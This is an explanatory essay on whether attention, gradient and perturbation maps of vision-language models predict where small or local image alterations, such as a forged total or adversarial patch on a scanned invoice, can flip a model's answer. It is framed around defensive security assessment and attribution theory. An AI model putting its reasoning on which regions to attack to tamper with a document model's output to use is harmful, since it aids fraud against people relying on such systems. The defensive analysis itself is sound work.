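# Can attention and saliency maps predict where a multimodal model is vulnerable?

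## What the maps measure and what "vulnerable" means

A saliency map is a heatmap that scores the parts of an input by their supposed importance to a model's output. On a photograph, warm colors mark the parts with higher scores. Researchers first drew these maps for image classifiers and now also draw them for vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text together and answer in text. A common kind for VLMs is the attention map, which shows the attention weights from the model's text positions to each part of the image. Any procedure that produces such scores, whether from gradients, attention or perturbation, is called an attribution method.

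Suppose an accounts clerk gives a VLM a scanned invoice and asks for the total. The model answers "418 dollars", and a heatmap highlights the bottom right corner, where the total is printed. The clerk may find this reassuring, since the answer seems to be based on the right line. A security engineer wants to know where a small change to the page would alter the answer, because tampering with one spot is easier for an attacker than tampering with the whole page. Whether the heatmap helps the engineer depends on what it measures, which differs a good deal between methods.

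### How a VLM reads an image

The model first divides the image into patches. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) split an image of H by W pixels into squares of P by P pixels, which gives N = HW/P² patches. A 224-pixel square image with 16-pixel patches yields 196. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, the encoder adds a code for its position, and a stack of transformer layers processes the vectors. Those layers let every patch exchange information with every other, so by the top of the stack the vector for the invoice's bottom right corner may also carry information from the letterhead.

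The encoder's output then goes to a language model. LLaVA, an early open VLM described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), uses a single trainable matrix to project each image vector into the space of the language model's word embeddings. Each projected vector, called a visual token, represents one small square of the image and sits in the same sequence as the words of the question. The language model then writes its answer one token at a time. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, treats the combination of encoder, projector and language model as the minimal template.

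Newer models depart from it in ways that affect how a map is drawn. Qwen3-VL (Qwen, 2025) merges each 2 × 2 block of encoder vectors into one visual token, so one cell of a heatmap covers four patches. It also takes features from three depths of the encoder and adds them at the first three layers of the language model. According to *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026), these added features share the grid of the original tokens, whereas the DeepStack design that inspired Qwen's version feeds in enlarged crops with four times as many tokens as the first view. With those crops, one spot on the invoice has several visual tokens, and whoever draws the map must decide how to combine them.

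Text positions read from visual tokens through attention, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, defined as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Take one text position *i*. It has a query vector $q_i$, and every position *j* from which it may read has a key vector $k_j$ (of length $d_k$, like the query) and a value vector $v_j$. The weight on *j* is

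$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

and position *i* receives the weighted sum $\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$. The weights are positive and add up to one. They range over everything earlier in the sequence, which for an answer token usually means the image, the question and the words of the answer so far.

An attention map shows the weights $a_{ij}$ but not the values $v_j$, so it can mislead readers about how much each token contributes to the output. For example, if three visual tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If their values are, for simplicity, the single numbers 0.1, 3 and 0, the tokens add 0.07, 0.73 and 0 to the output. The second token has little more than a third of the first token's weight but contributes eleven times as much. Attention sinks, tokens that receive much attention but contribute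 little to the answer, are an extreme case of this mismatch between weight and contribution.

A model also has no single attention map. Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values, so a model with 36 layers and 32 heads per layer produces 1,152 separate sets of weights for every text token. Anyone making a map has to choose which weights to use and how to combine them. *Gaze Prompts* (2026), a paper on robot control, gives one complete method. It averages the attention from the instruction's words over all those words and all heads, keeps only the weights on one camera's visual tokens, averages layers 8 to 13 of 18, and reshapes the result into a 16 × 16 grid. It uses the middle layers on the grounds that early layers spread their attention almost evenly and late ones concentrate it on sinks.

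Other papers compute their maps differently. *Vision-Language Grounding as Bidirectional Concept Correspondence* (2026) averages attention over the heads and over the words of a single phrase, and shows layer 20. *Token-Based Affordance Grounding with Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reads attention from a word the model has generated, and compares individual heads with averages across a layer or across all layers. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) maps the same image with all heads, with a selected twenty, and with all but those twenty. *Beyond Static Cropping* (2026) contrasts attention under the user's question with attention under a prompt that lacks it, to filter out attention that would appear whatever the question.

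The final formatting steps also change how a viewer interprets the map. Restricting it to visual tokens discards the share of attention that went to the text, and rescaling the colors stretches the remaining values to fill the full color range. The invoice would therefore look equally bright whether 3 percent or 60 percent of the answer's attention went to the image.

### What the other scores mean

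A deep layer attends to positions whose vectors already mix many inputs. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed attention rollout in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* to trace these mixtures back to the input tokens. Rollout averages the heads in each layer to get $W_l$, then blends the result equally with the identity matrix, $A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I$, to account for the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. It then multiplies the matrices from the bottom layer upward, $\tilde{A}_l = A_l\tilde{A}_{l-1}$, which adds up all paths from an input token to a given position. For example, if the answer position gives a question word a weight of 0.6, and that word gives an image patch a weight of 0.5 one layer down, blending halves both weights and the path adds 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 to the patch's score.

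A rollout score is therefore the share of information that would arrive if attention carried it in fixed proportions and nothing else happened on the way. But transformer blocks also contain normalization steps and small feed-forward networks, as *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) points out, and rollout tracks neither. Rollout also doesn't depend on the output being explained. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) makes this point about classifiers. In a VLM, it means that "418" and "481" would get the same map as candidates for the next token. Abnar and Zuidema warn that in models that write text from left to right, early tokens accumulate weight just because more positions can attend to them. In a VLM that processes the page row by row before the question, that bias would presumably inflate the letterhead's score.

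Gradient maps measure how sensitive a model's output is to each pixel. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) approximates a classifier's score near a given image by a linear function, $S(I)\approx w^{\top}I+b$, where $w$ is the derivative of the score with respect to the pixels. The map shows the size of that derivative at each pixel (the largest across the color channels) and takes one backward pass to compute. With a VLM, the score is typically the logit or log-probability of an answer token. Simonyan and colleagues interpret large values as marking the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. Of the standard definitions, this is the closest to the security engineer's question, but it holds only for images very close to the original.

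The catch can be severe. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, $f(x)=1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, though the output plainly depends on *x*. Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the actual input:

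$$IG_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, this comes to 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, but a poor baseline makes them misleading. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that an all-zero baseline, a black image, makes the method miss black objects. On the invoice, the factor $(x_i - x_i')$ would give pure black ink a score of exactly zero, and all the credit would go to the paper around it.

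Pixel gradients tend to look speckled. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) instead computes gradients at the last convolutional layer of an image network, whose output is a set of coarse feature maps $A_k$. It averages the gradient of the chosen output over each map to get a weight $\omega_k$, sums the weighted maps, and sets negative totals to zero. A high Grad-CAM score marks a broad region whose features at that layer increase the chosen output.

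Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, combined gradients with attention for models that handle text and images at once. Heads differ in how much they matter, and a plain average lets idle heads blur the picture. So they multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, drop the negative products, and only then average over heads:

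$$\bar{A}=\mathbb{E}_h\left[(\nabla A\odot A)^{+}\right]$$

A relevancy matrix *R* starts as the identity, with each token relevant only to itself, and every layer updates it by $R \leftarrow R+\bar{A}R$. The row for the position that produces the output holds a score for every word and every visual token. Models that process the two streams separately and link them by cross-attention need further rules. Unlike rollout scores, these scores depend on the answer being examined. Because the negative products have been removed, the map does not show which regions counted against "418".

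Unlike the methods so far, which need access to the model's weights, perturbation methods need only its outputs. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered portions of an image and observed how the classifier's output changed, a technique now known as occlusion. The score is the difference between the outputs with and without a region covered, so it measures whether that region is necessary when the rest of the image remains. It can therefore miss redundant evidence. If the invoice prints the amount under both "total" and "amount due", covering either may change nothing, and both would look unimportant.

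*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) hides many parts of the image at once. It switches off random cells of a coarse grid, enlarges the grid to the size of the image, shifts it slightly, and runs the model on what remains visible. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that a pixel's score then amounts to the model's average output over the masks that keep that pixel. Because the second copy of the total is sometimes hidden too, the first gets some credit. Each map takes thousands of runs.

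LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) also uses masked copies of the image. It divides the image into segments, hides random sets of them, and fits a linear model that predicts the network's output from which segments are visible, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Each segment's score is its coefficient in the linear model, so the scores describe the network only as well as the linear model approximates it.

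SHAP borrows the Shapley value from the theory of cost sharing. It starts from the baseline, restores the features one at a time in some order, and records how much each one changes the output. A feature's score is its average contribution over all orders. With *n* features there are *n*! orders, or 10,000 factorial if each pixel of a 100 × 100 image is a feature, so in practice people group pixels and sample orders.

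Two attribution methods can give different results without either being wrong, as a simple function discussed by Sundararajan and colleagues shows. The output is min(x₁, x₂), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the path from the baseline to the input. Shapley averaging gives each variable one half, because the output rises from 0 to 1 only when the second variable is changed to its input value, and each variable is second in half of the orderings.

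*AnswerMap* (2026) reverses occlusion by showing the VLM only part of the image instead of hiding part of it. It cuts the image into horizontal and vertical bands, shows the model each band alone, and asks whether the band contains the target. Each cell's score is the product of the "yes" probabilities for its row and column. This measures sufficiency, or whether a region is enough by itself. On the invoice with two totals, both totals could score high under *AnswerMap* and near zero under occlusion.

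### Importance, sensitivity, vulnerability and correctness

People read at least four different things off a heatmap.

| Quantity | Question | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-input importance | How much does the output change when this region of an unattacked image disappears? | Hide the region and run the model again |
| Sensitivity | How steeply does the output respond to a tiny change here? | Compute the gradient |
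| Worst-case vulnerability | How far can an adversary move the output by altering only this region, within a fixed limit? | Search for the most damaging alteration |
| Correctness | Is the answer true? | Check it against the facts |

Write f(x) for the score the model gives its original answer on image *x*, and *r* for a region. Importance is $f(x)-f(x_{\setminus r})$, where $x_{\setminus r}$ is the image with *r* hidden. Sensitivity is the length of the gradient over the pixels of *r*. Vulnerability is

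$$V_r(\varepsilon)=\max_{\delta\text{ within }r,\ \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\left[f(x)-f(x+\delta)\right]$$

the largest drop that any alteration $\delta$ of size at most $\varepsilon$ can cause inside the region.

For very small $\varepsilon$, vulnerability is roughly $\varepsilon$ times the length of the gradient, so a gradient map and a vulnerability map nearly coincide. As the limit grows, the two can differ. In the flat example above, the gradient at *x* = 2 is zero, yet an attacker who may move *x* by 1.5 can cut the output from 1 to 0.5. For the minimum function at (1, 3), an attacker who can lower one number by at most 0.5 can reduce the output only by lowering x₁, as integrated gradients would suggest. If the attacker can lower a number by up to 3, changing either one can bring the output to zero, which fits the even split of the Shapley scores. Which map is the better guide therefore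 depends on the attacker's limit, which neither map takes into account.

If the limit lets an attacker repaint a region at will, the region's vulnerability is at least as large as its importance, because hiding the region is one of the attacker's options. A region that matters on the clean image is therefore worth attacking. Unimportant regions can be vulnerable too. Hiding the blank margin of the invoice probably changes nothing, but an attacker could fill the margin with an adversarial patch (a visible patch designed to make a model err when placed in a scene) or a printed line with a different total. If the attacker may only change pixel values slightly, importance no longer sets a minimum for vulnerability, since graying out the total goes far beyond the limit.

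The definition should also include the attacker's goal. Making the model output any wrong total is easier than making it output "4,180", and the best region to attack may differ between the two. So one page has many vulnerability maps, one for each combination of limit and goal. They are all hard to compute because the maximum in the formula runs over an enormous space of possible alterations. An attack that finds a damaging alteration proves that the region is at least that vulnerable, but if an attack fails, a better one might still succeed.

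Some attribution methods do take attacks into account. Boundary-based integrated gradients, which Wang and colleagues describe in their review, replace the black baseline with the closest adversarial example, the nearest input at which the model's prediction changes. The scores then show how much each part of the image contributes to the change in the model's output between the original image and that example. This is more useful to the engineer than a comparison with a black image, but the attack may alter every region slightly and need not resemble anything an attacker confined to one corner could do.

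The clerk wanted to know whether the answer was correct. A map can highlight the right line even when the answer is wrong, because the model may use the digits there but misread a 3 as an 8. A model can also get the total right from the line items while the map shows little heat on the printed total. Inferring correctness from location therefore requires separate evidence that this model tends to be right when it uses that spot.

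### Faithful maps and convincing maps

A map is faithful to the degree that it reflects what drives the model's output, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to people. It can be one without the other. Wang and colleagues discuss the well-known case of a classifier that calls a husky a wolf because there is snow behind it. Some gradient methods partly reconstruct the input image regardless of what the model is doing, so they may outline the dog. A viewer would find that map sensible but be wrong about the cause. A faithful map would highlight the snow, which might look like an error to the same viewer.

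Agreement with human-drawn boxes around objects is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness. Petsiuk and colleagues argue that human judgment cannot establish whether an explanation shows the true cause of a model's decision, and they propose measuring the effect of removing pixels instead. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that this test is also hard to interpret, because an odd-looking map or a score that fails to drop may be due to the model, the attribution method, or the unnatural image that the removal created.

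Even a perfectly faithful map would not be enough for the engineer. It describes how the model handled the invoice it was given, but assessing an attack requires knowing how the model would handle an invoice it has not yet been given.

Studies that compare maps with errors, interventions or attacks mostly rely on a handful of measures:

- Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers, such as heat in a region and the effect of covering it, follow a straight line.
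- Spearman correlation does the same for rank order alone, so it rewards a map that sorts regions correctly even if the sizes of its scores are off.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case (say, a wrong answer) above a random negative one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.
- The deletion score, which *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) takes over from the work on RISE, is the area under the curve of the model's probability as pixels disappear in order of decreasing heat, and lower is better because a steep fall suggests that the hot pixels mattered.
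- Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal, and it means little until one knows the limit, the goal, and whether the count includes inputs that the model already got wrong.

The deletion test, a simpler relative of the deletion score, removes the regions a map ranks highest and compares the effect with that of removing random regions of the same size. *AnswerMap*, for instance, grays out the 8 highest-ranked cells of an 8 × 8 grid, asks the question again, and counts how often a correct answer changes. The random control is essential because graying out an eighth of any invoice will sometimes change the answer, wherever the gray falls.

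## What theory allows a map to predict

A model small enough to work through by hand shows how an attention map, a deletion test and a search for the worst case can each single out a different part of an image.

### One head, three patches

Suppose one attention head reads three image patches to answer a yes-or-no question. Its score is the weighted sum of the patches' values, and a positive score means "yes". With weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 and values of 0.1, 2.0 and −1.0, the score is

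$$0.70\times 0.1+0.20\times 2.0+0.10\times(-1.0)=0.37$$

so the answer is "yes". On an attention map, patch 1 would be by far the brightest and patch 3 barely visible.

When one patch is deleted, the other two share the full weight in their original proportions. Without patch 1, patches 2 and 3 get 0.67 and 0.33, and the score rises to 1.00. Without patch 2, the score drops to −0.04 and the answer becomes "no". Without patch 3, the score is 0.52. Patch 2 therefore ranks first in the deletion test. The test also shows that patch 1, the brightest on the attention map, was holding the score down.

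Suppose an attacker can shift one patch's attention logit, the raw number that the softmax turns into a weight, by up to 2 in either direction. Raising a logit by 2 multiplies the patch's weight by e², or about 7.4, before the softmax rescales all three weights to add up to one. Patch 3's weight rises from 0.10 to 0.74, the weights now total 1.64, and the score becomes (0.07 + 0.40 − 0.74)/1.64 = −0.16, which flips the answer. No permitted shift of either of the other two logits does this.

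| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Value | 0.1 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Score after deletion | 1.00 | −0.04 | 0.52 |
| Lowest score the attacker can reach | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.16 |

Deletion misses patch 3 because deleting a patch is the same as lowering its logit without limit, and the damage from patch 3 comes from raising its logit. Patch 3 is evidence against "yes" that gets little weight on the clean image, and the attacker only has to increase that weight.

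The ranking also depends on the attacker's limit. Below about 1.24, lowering patch 2 reduces the score more than raising patch 3 does. Patch 3 can flip the answer once the limit passes 1.55, and patch 2 once it passes 2.59. Patch 1 can never flip it. Real attackers change pixels, which alters keys and values together across many layers, so the example proves only that the three rankings can differ. Finding out how often they differ in practice requires measuring real attacks.

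### When a gradient map is enough

There is one case in which a map provably predicts vulnerability. Let ℓ(x) be the loss, here minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives its original answer, and let $g_i$ be its derivative with respect to pixel value *i*. The attacker may change each pixel value in region *r* by at most ε. For small enough changes the loss is nearly linear:

$$\ell(x+\delta)\approx \ell(x)+\sum_{i\in r} g_i\,\delta_i$$

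The attacker can choose each $\delta_i$ separately, and does best with +ε where the derivative is positive and −ε where it is negative. Each pixel value then adds $\varepsilon|g_i|$, so the largest possible increase is

$$\varepsilon\sum_{i\in r}|g_i|$$

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, prove the general form of this result for whole images. If the attacker's limit is on the overall (Euclidean) size of the change instead of on each pixel, the Euclidean length of the gradient replaces the sum. They also point out that an attack has a much larger effect than random noise of the same size because the attacker's changes all push the loss the same way, while random ones mostly cancel.

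Because the formula is a sum, the brightest spot on a gradient map may not be in the most vulnerable region. A 16 × 16 color patch has 768 pixel values. If each has a derivative of 0.002, the patch scores about 1.5, three times as much as a patch with one derivative of 0.5 and the rest zero. But a viewer would notice the single bright pixel first. The classic map of Simonyan and colleagues also keeps only the largest derivative among a pixel's color channels, so adding up the map's values gives the wrong total.

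Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure how well the linear approximation holds with γ, the largest gap between the actual loss and that approximation anywhere within the attacker's limit. They prove that the loss can change by no more than the linear prediction plus γ. The definition also implies that a region's true worst case lies within γ of ε∑|gᵢ|, so a gradient map ranks two regions correctly whenever their scores differ by more than 2γ. Relying on this guarantee requires an estimate of γ for the particular model and image.

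Estimates of γ vary widely with how the model was trained. Qin and colleagues measured it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, for networks trained on attacked images in which each pixel could change by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. When the training attacks took only one or two gradient steps, γ was on the order of 10. A model that assigns equal probability to all ten classes has a loss of only 2.3, so an error of that size makes the linear prediction useless. Training on these weak attacks had made the loss surface so irregular that gradients no longer led to damaging inputs, although such inputs still existed nearby. With four or more steps, γ fell to the order of 0.1.

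*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) compares ordinary and robust training on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. Measured with random perturbations, the departure from linearity was about a hundred times smaller in the robustly trained models. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues are more optimistic about gradients in general. In their experiments, a network's average gradient size closely tracked its average vulnerability, which suggests that first-order effects dominate. But those averages compare whole networks, while the security engineer has to compare regions of one invoice. All these measurements come from image classifiers, so they don't show how large γ is in a VLM.

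The linear prediction can fail badly, as it does in the three-patch example. The derivative of the score with respect to a patch's logit is the patch's weight times the difference between its value and the score, which gives −0.19, 0.33 and −0.14. Extending those slopes to a shift of 2 predicts lowest scores of −0.01, −0.28 and 0.10. These predictions imply that the attacker can flip the answer at patch 1 or patch 2 but not at patch 3, when in fact the attacker can flip it only at patch 3. The linear prediction overestimates the drop at patch 2 because that patch has only 0.20 of the weight to lose. It underestimates the drop at patch 3 because a small softmax weight grows faster and faster as its logit rises.

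### Why attention and Grad-CAM measure something else

The same derivative appears in a theorem about attention. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, work out exact explanations for a classifier with a single attention layer. Their setting is text, but the algebra applies equally to patches. With one head, the gradient of the output with respect to the embedding of token *t* is

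$$\alpha_t\left[W_v^{\top}W_\ell^{\top}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,W_\ell\Big(v_t-\sum_s\alpha_s v_s\Big)W_k^{\top}q\right]$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the token's attention weight, and the matrices $W_v$, $W_k$ and $W_\ell$ produce values, keys and the final output. The first term in the brackets covers changes to what the token contributes, and the second covers changes to how much attention it attracts.

An attention map shows only the factor in front of the brackets and omits everything inside them, including the sign. That factor explains why attention and gradients often correlate in a one-layer model, as Lopardo and colleagues note, though they warn that the correlation may not hold in deeper models. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) similarly argues for considering the size of the vectors that the weights multiply. Experiments that swap in different attention weights examine the same limitation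 in trained models.

The factor in front also makes the gradient very small for any token that receives very little attention, whatever the token contains. A gradient map will therefore rank a patch like patch 3 low even when a moderate attack there would succeed.

Grad-CAM goes wrong in another way because it averages the gradient over each feature map, which gives every cell in the map the same weight. Suppose a feature map has four cells, with a gradient of 4 in one and 0 in the rest. The average is 1, so the three cells that have no effect on the output still receive credit in proportion to their activations. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) identifies this averaging as the reason Grad-CAM can highlight places that do not raise the class score, and proposes a version without it.

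In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) studied a simple network with random weights and no connections from the lower half of the image. They proved that if the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM score in that half is positive wherever the image contains anything. They then trained a larger classifier on ImageNet with a similar cut, so that the bottom 24 percent of the image could not affect the output. The model still reached 87.0 percent top-5 accuracy (the right label was among its five best guesses), and Grad-CAM still highlighted parts of the disconnected band. Importance, sensitivity and vulnerability are all exactly zero there, so an engineer who followed the map would spend time defending a part of the image that no attacker can use.

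### Changing the map without changing the model's answers

For a VLM's gradient map, the choice between an answer token's logit (before the softmax) and its log-probability (after it) matters more than it seems. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, start from the fact that a softmax ignores any amount added equally to all logits:

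$$\frac{e^{f_i(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+g(x)}}=\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The function *g* can be anything. Suppose the only candidates for the invoice total are "418", with a logit of 3, and "481", with a logit of 1, which gives probabilities of 88 and 12 percent. If *g* is a function of the letterhead's pixels, adding it to both logits leaves the probabilities the same on this invoice and on every altered version of it, so every attack works as well as before. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of *g*, which can be chosen to make the letterhead arbitrarily bright on the map. Two models with identical vulnerabilities can therefore have completely different logit-gradient maps.

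*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this change on a classifier, using a photograph that contains a soccer ball. After the change, Grad-CAM maps computed from logits are wrong, while those computed after the softmax are unchanged. The problem can also arise without tampering, because ordinary training leaves *g* unconstrained. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) explains that training creates no pressure toward any systematic relation between logit shifts and image features. The problem is easy to avoid, because the gradient of the log-probability, or of the difference between two logits, does not contain *g*.

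Logit gradients can be arbitrary, yet they look orderly in trained models. Srinivas and Fleuret suspect this is because a classifier's logits also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like, which the gradients reflect. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, and added a training term that strengthened or weakened this image model. Strengthening it made the gradients better at finding pixels that one can erase without losing accuracy, and weakening it made them worse.

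Then they used each network's gradients to choose which pixels to erase from an ordinary network's input. The strengthened network's gradients worked better than the ordinary network's own. This casts doubt on treating a good deletion result as proof that a map reflects the decisions of the model under test. Some of the success evidently comes from information about which parts of a typical image matter, and a map made from a different model can contain that information.

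Loss gradients avoid the shift problem but have other weaknesses. In their appendix, Srinivas and Fleuret add a sine wave of tiny height and very high frequency to the loss. A wave of height 0.001 and frequency 10,000 changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change each derivative by up to 10. The change in loss that any attack causes therefore shifts by at most 0.002, while the map may become unrecognizable.

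They also note that loss gradients shrink toward zero when the model is very confident. With two candidate answers, the gradient includes a factor of one minus the probability of the chosen answer, so at 99.99 percent confidence the first-order formula predicts that changes anywhere on the page can do almost no damage. A larger change can still flip the answer, as with the flat ReLU function.

### Duplicate evidence

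Deletion tests avoid gradients altogether, but they can miss redundant evidence, as with the invoice that prints its total twice. If the model needs to read only one copy, it computes a logical OR, with 1 for a visible copy and 0 for a hidden one:

| First copy | Second copy | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Measured from the top row, each copy has an importance of 0, but hiding both has an effect of 1. Shapley averaging would give each copy one half, because whichever copy comes first in the ordering gets the credit.

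The obvious fix is to hide patches in groups, but the number of possible groups grows rapidly with group size. An image with 196 patches has 19,110 pairs and more than 1.2 million triples. If the image contains three copies of the total, even hiding pairs would reveal nothing, because one copy would always remain visible.

The deletion map's zeros correctly indicate that an attacker who can blot out only one small spot is harmless here. They mislead the engineer if the attacker can reach both copies, and they don't show where those copies are.

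Maps do worse on an OR whose inputs are all off, as with a blank margin that an attacker can fill. If the invoice has no "PAID" stamp, the model answers "no" whichever patch is hidden, but a forged stamp would change the answer. Shapley scores don't help in this case if the baseline is a blank page, because the model answers "no" to that too, and there is no difference in output to divide among the patches.

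### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large and popular family of attribution methods cannot avoid all these problems. The family, which includes integrated gradients and SHAP, is defined by two properties. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would have if its function were the whole model.

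The theorem also assumes a rich class of possible models. For any behavior the user wants to test for near the input, the class must contain models that behave that way there and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Moderately sized ReLU networks satisfy this. The baseline must also lie outside the neighborhood under study, as a black image usually does.

Suppose a user has only the attribution scores and wants to know whether the output is flat or steep as one feature varies within a given distance. Any rule the user applies has a guaranteed rate of correct alarms on steep models that is no higher than its worst-case rate of false alarms on flat ones, so its guarantee is no better than that of random guessing.

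A single pixel is enough to see why. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual pixel value 1, and compare two models:

- Model A outputs 0 at the baseline, rises to 1 by the time the pixel reaches 0.8, and then stays at 1 up to 1.2.
- Model B also outputs 0 at the baseline, sinks to −1 at 0.8, and then climbs steeply to 3 at 1.2, passing through 1 when the pixel value is 1.

Completeness requires the pixel's score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0, which is 1 in both models. An attacker who can move the pixel by 0.2 cannot change model A's output but can push model B's from 1 to −1. A third model could match B near the input but output 1 at the baseline, which would give its pixel a score of 0. The score therefore depends on the output at the baseline, which the attacker cannot reach.

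Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient answers this question perfectly once the neighborhood is small enough, while integrated gradients and SHAP can fail even then. The theorem does not apply to attention maps, because their weights add up to one whatever the output is, or to one-at-a-time deletion, because it is incomplete, as the OR example shows. Both methods have the separate problems described above.

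A theorem about all possible networks need not describe the ones that training produces. Model B is a strange function, and perhaps real models rarely look like it. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theory leaves this open, but they offer two kinds of evidence against relying on that possibility. First, they consider the simple functions $ax^n-x$, with *a* drawn at random from a bell curve. For suitable baselines, the sign of any complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the slope at *x* = 1 between a quarter and half of the time.

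Second, they trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of small images. They then compared the scores with what happened when they varied single features by up to 10 percent of their range. Integrated gradients and SHAP were near chance in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better than chance on some of the tables but not on the images.

The image results deserve some caution because they concern individual pixels in small classifiers, where changing one pixel barely moves the output. With changes smaller than those reported, the experiments ran into floating-point problems because the output did not move at all. A patch of several hundred pixels may behave more predictably. Even so, anyone who claims that training makes these scores reliable now has to show it for the model and task in question.

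In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that for some continuous models, no map can both vary smoothly with the input and always point toward a change big enough to achieve some goal, such as a different decision. They frame such maps as help for people who want a loan or another outcome, but the same mathematics applies to an attacker.

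The function x² shows why a map that changes smoothly can fail to point to a working attack. An attacker who wants to raise x² by 1 and can move x by at most 2 must go left when x is below −0.75 and right when x is above 0.75, while either direction works in between. A smooth map that is correct in both outer regions must pass through zero somewhere between them, and there it indicates neither direction. A map that always points to a working attack may therefore have to change abruptly between nearly identical invoices. Fokkema and colleagues suggest reporting a set of directions instead of a single one.

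More recent theory has mostly added to these limits. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that the usual axioms, including completeness and linearity, tend to force similar attributions. So when two methods share those axioms, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, checked in the proof assistant Lean, about ranking features that vary together, as neighboring patches usually do. When several models fit the data equally well but use such features differently, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across them, and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair. This is a problem for an attacker who uses a map of one model to attack another. It matters less to an engineer who has the deployed model and needs a map of only that model.

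Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, reviews the experimental record on saliency and attention and likewise finds no guarantees that hold regardless of the task. Bilodeau and colleagues propose stating the task precisely and then querying the model directly. To test whether the output can move by more than some threshold, one can sample random changes within the allowed range, run the model on each, and report a vulnerability if any of them moves the output past the threshold. This test never raises a false alarm, and it becomes less likely to miss a vulnerability as the number of samples grows, provided there is a known bound on how fast the output can change.

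The number of runs needed depends heavily on how many features may change at once. Suppose a model's output can change no faster than its input, and we want to detect whether moving a feature by 5 percent can move the output by more than 1 percent. For one feature, their formula gives a 92 percent chance of detection after five runs. For ten features together, they estimate that better than 90 percent detection takes roughly 20,000 runs, and this number grows exponentially as more features are added.

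A color patch has 768 pixel values, far too many to search by random sampling. The engineer has to use an optimizing attack instead, even though a failed attack would not prove the patch safe. A map could still help the engineer decide which of the 196 patches to attack first on a limited budget, and for that it only has to beat a random order.

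## Tests that randomize the model or swap its attention

The impossibility theorems do not settle how maps behave on trained networks. The experiments that started the dispute over this question tested only whether a map changes at all when the model changes.

### Replacing what the model learned with noise

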